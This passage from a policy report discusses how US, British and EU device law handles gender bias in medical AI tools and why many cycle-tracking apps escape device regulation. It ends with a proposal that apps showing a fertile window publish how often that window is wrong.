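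A cautious hospital might respond to the rule by rejecting any tool that uses a patient's sex as an input, even though the rule does not ban this. That could make care worse for women if the tool needs their sex to interpret a blood test. The hospital could defend itself better by recording why the tool uses sex and what errors it makes with and without that input.

Device law in the US and Great Britain focuses on whether a product is safe and works for its intended patients. In 2021, US, British and Canadian regulators published guiding principles under which datasets should represent those patients. These principles do not bind manufacturers, which helps explain why so few of the FDA summaries counted earlier gave results by sex. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stronger duties to monitor their devices and report serious incidents. According to Alderman and colleagues,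 the British regulator has also included STANDING Together in its plans for AI devices as a tool for identifying bias.

None of these laws has yet been shown to reduce gender bias in care. The EU's data rules cannot have done so, because they do not apply yet. The Section 1557 duty is recent, and a study would have to separate its effect from those of other changes hospitals made at the same time.

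### Which cycle apps escape device rules

Whether an app counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker says it is for. An app sold as a contraceptive is a device in the US, the EU and Great Britain. The FDA created a category for such apps when it authorised Natural Cycles in 2018, and it authorised a date-based contraceptive app from Clue in 2021. Makers of apps in this category must show in clinical tests that the app prevents pregnancy in its intended users.

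Ordinary period trackers are usually released without a regulator checking their predictions, because their makers present them as diaries that predict the next period and tell users not to rely on them for contraception. This can be true even when the app displays a fertile window. EU law treats apps that help people conceive as medical devices, but EU guidance has placed them in the lowest risk class. Devices in that class need no outside assessment, so the AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply to them.

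Users may not follow the maker's description, since someone who sees a marked fertile window could reasonably assume the other days are safe. The least regulated apps are also the most likely to rely on dates alone, a method that works worst for people with irregular cycles.

Treating every tracker as a medical device would protect some of these users, but it would be expensive for small developers and could leave people with fewer free apps. Regulators could instead require any app that shows a fertile window to publish how often the window is wrong, with separate figures for irregular cycles. The comparisons with hormone tests described earlier show that companies can measure this.
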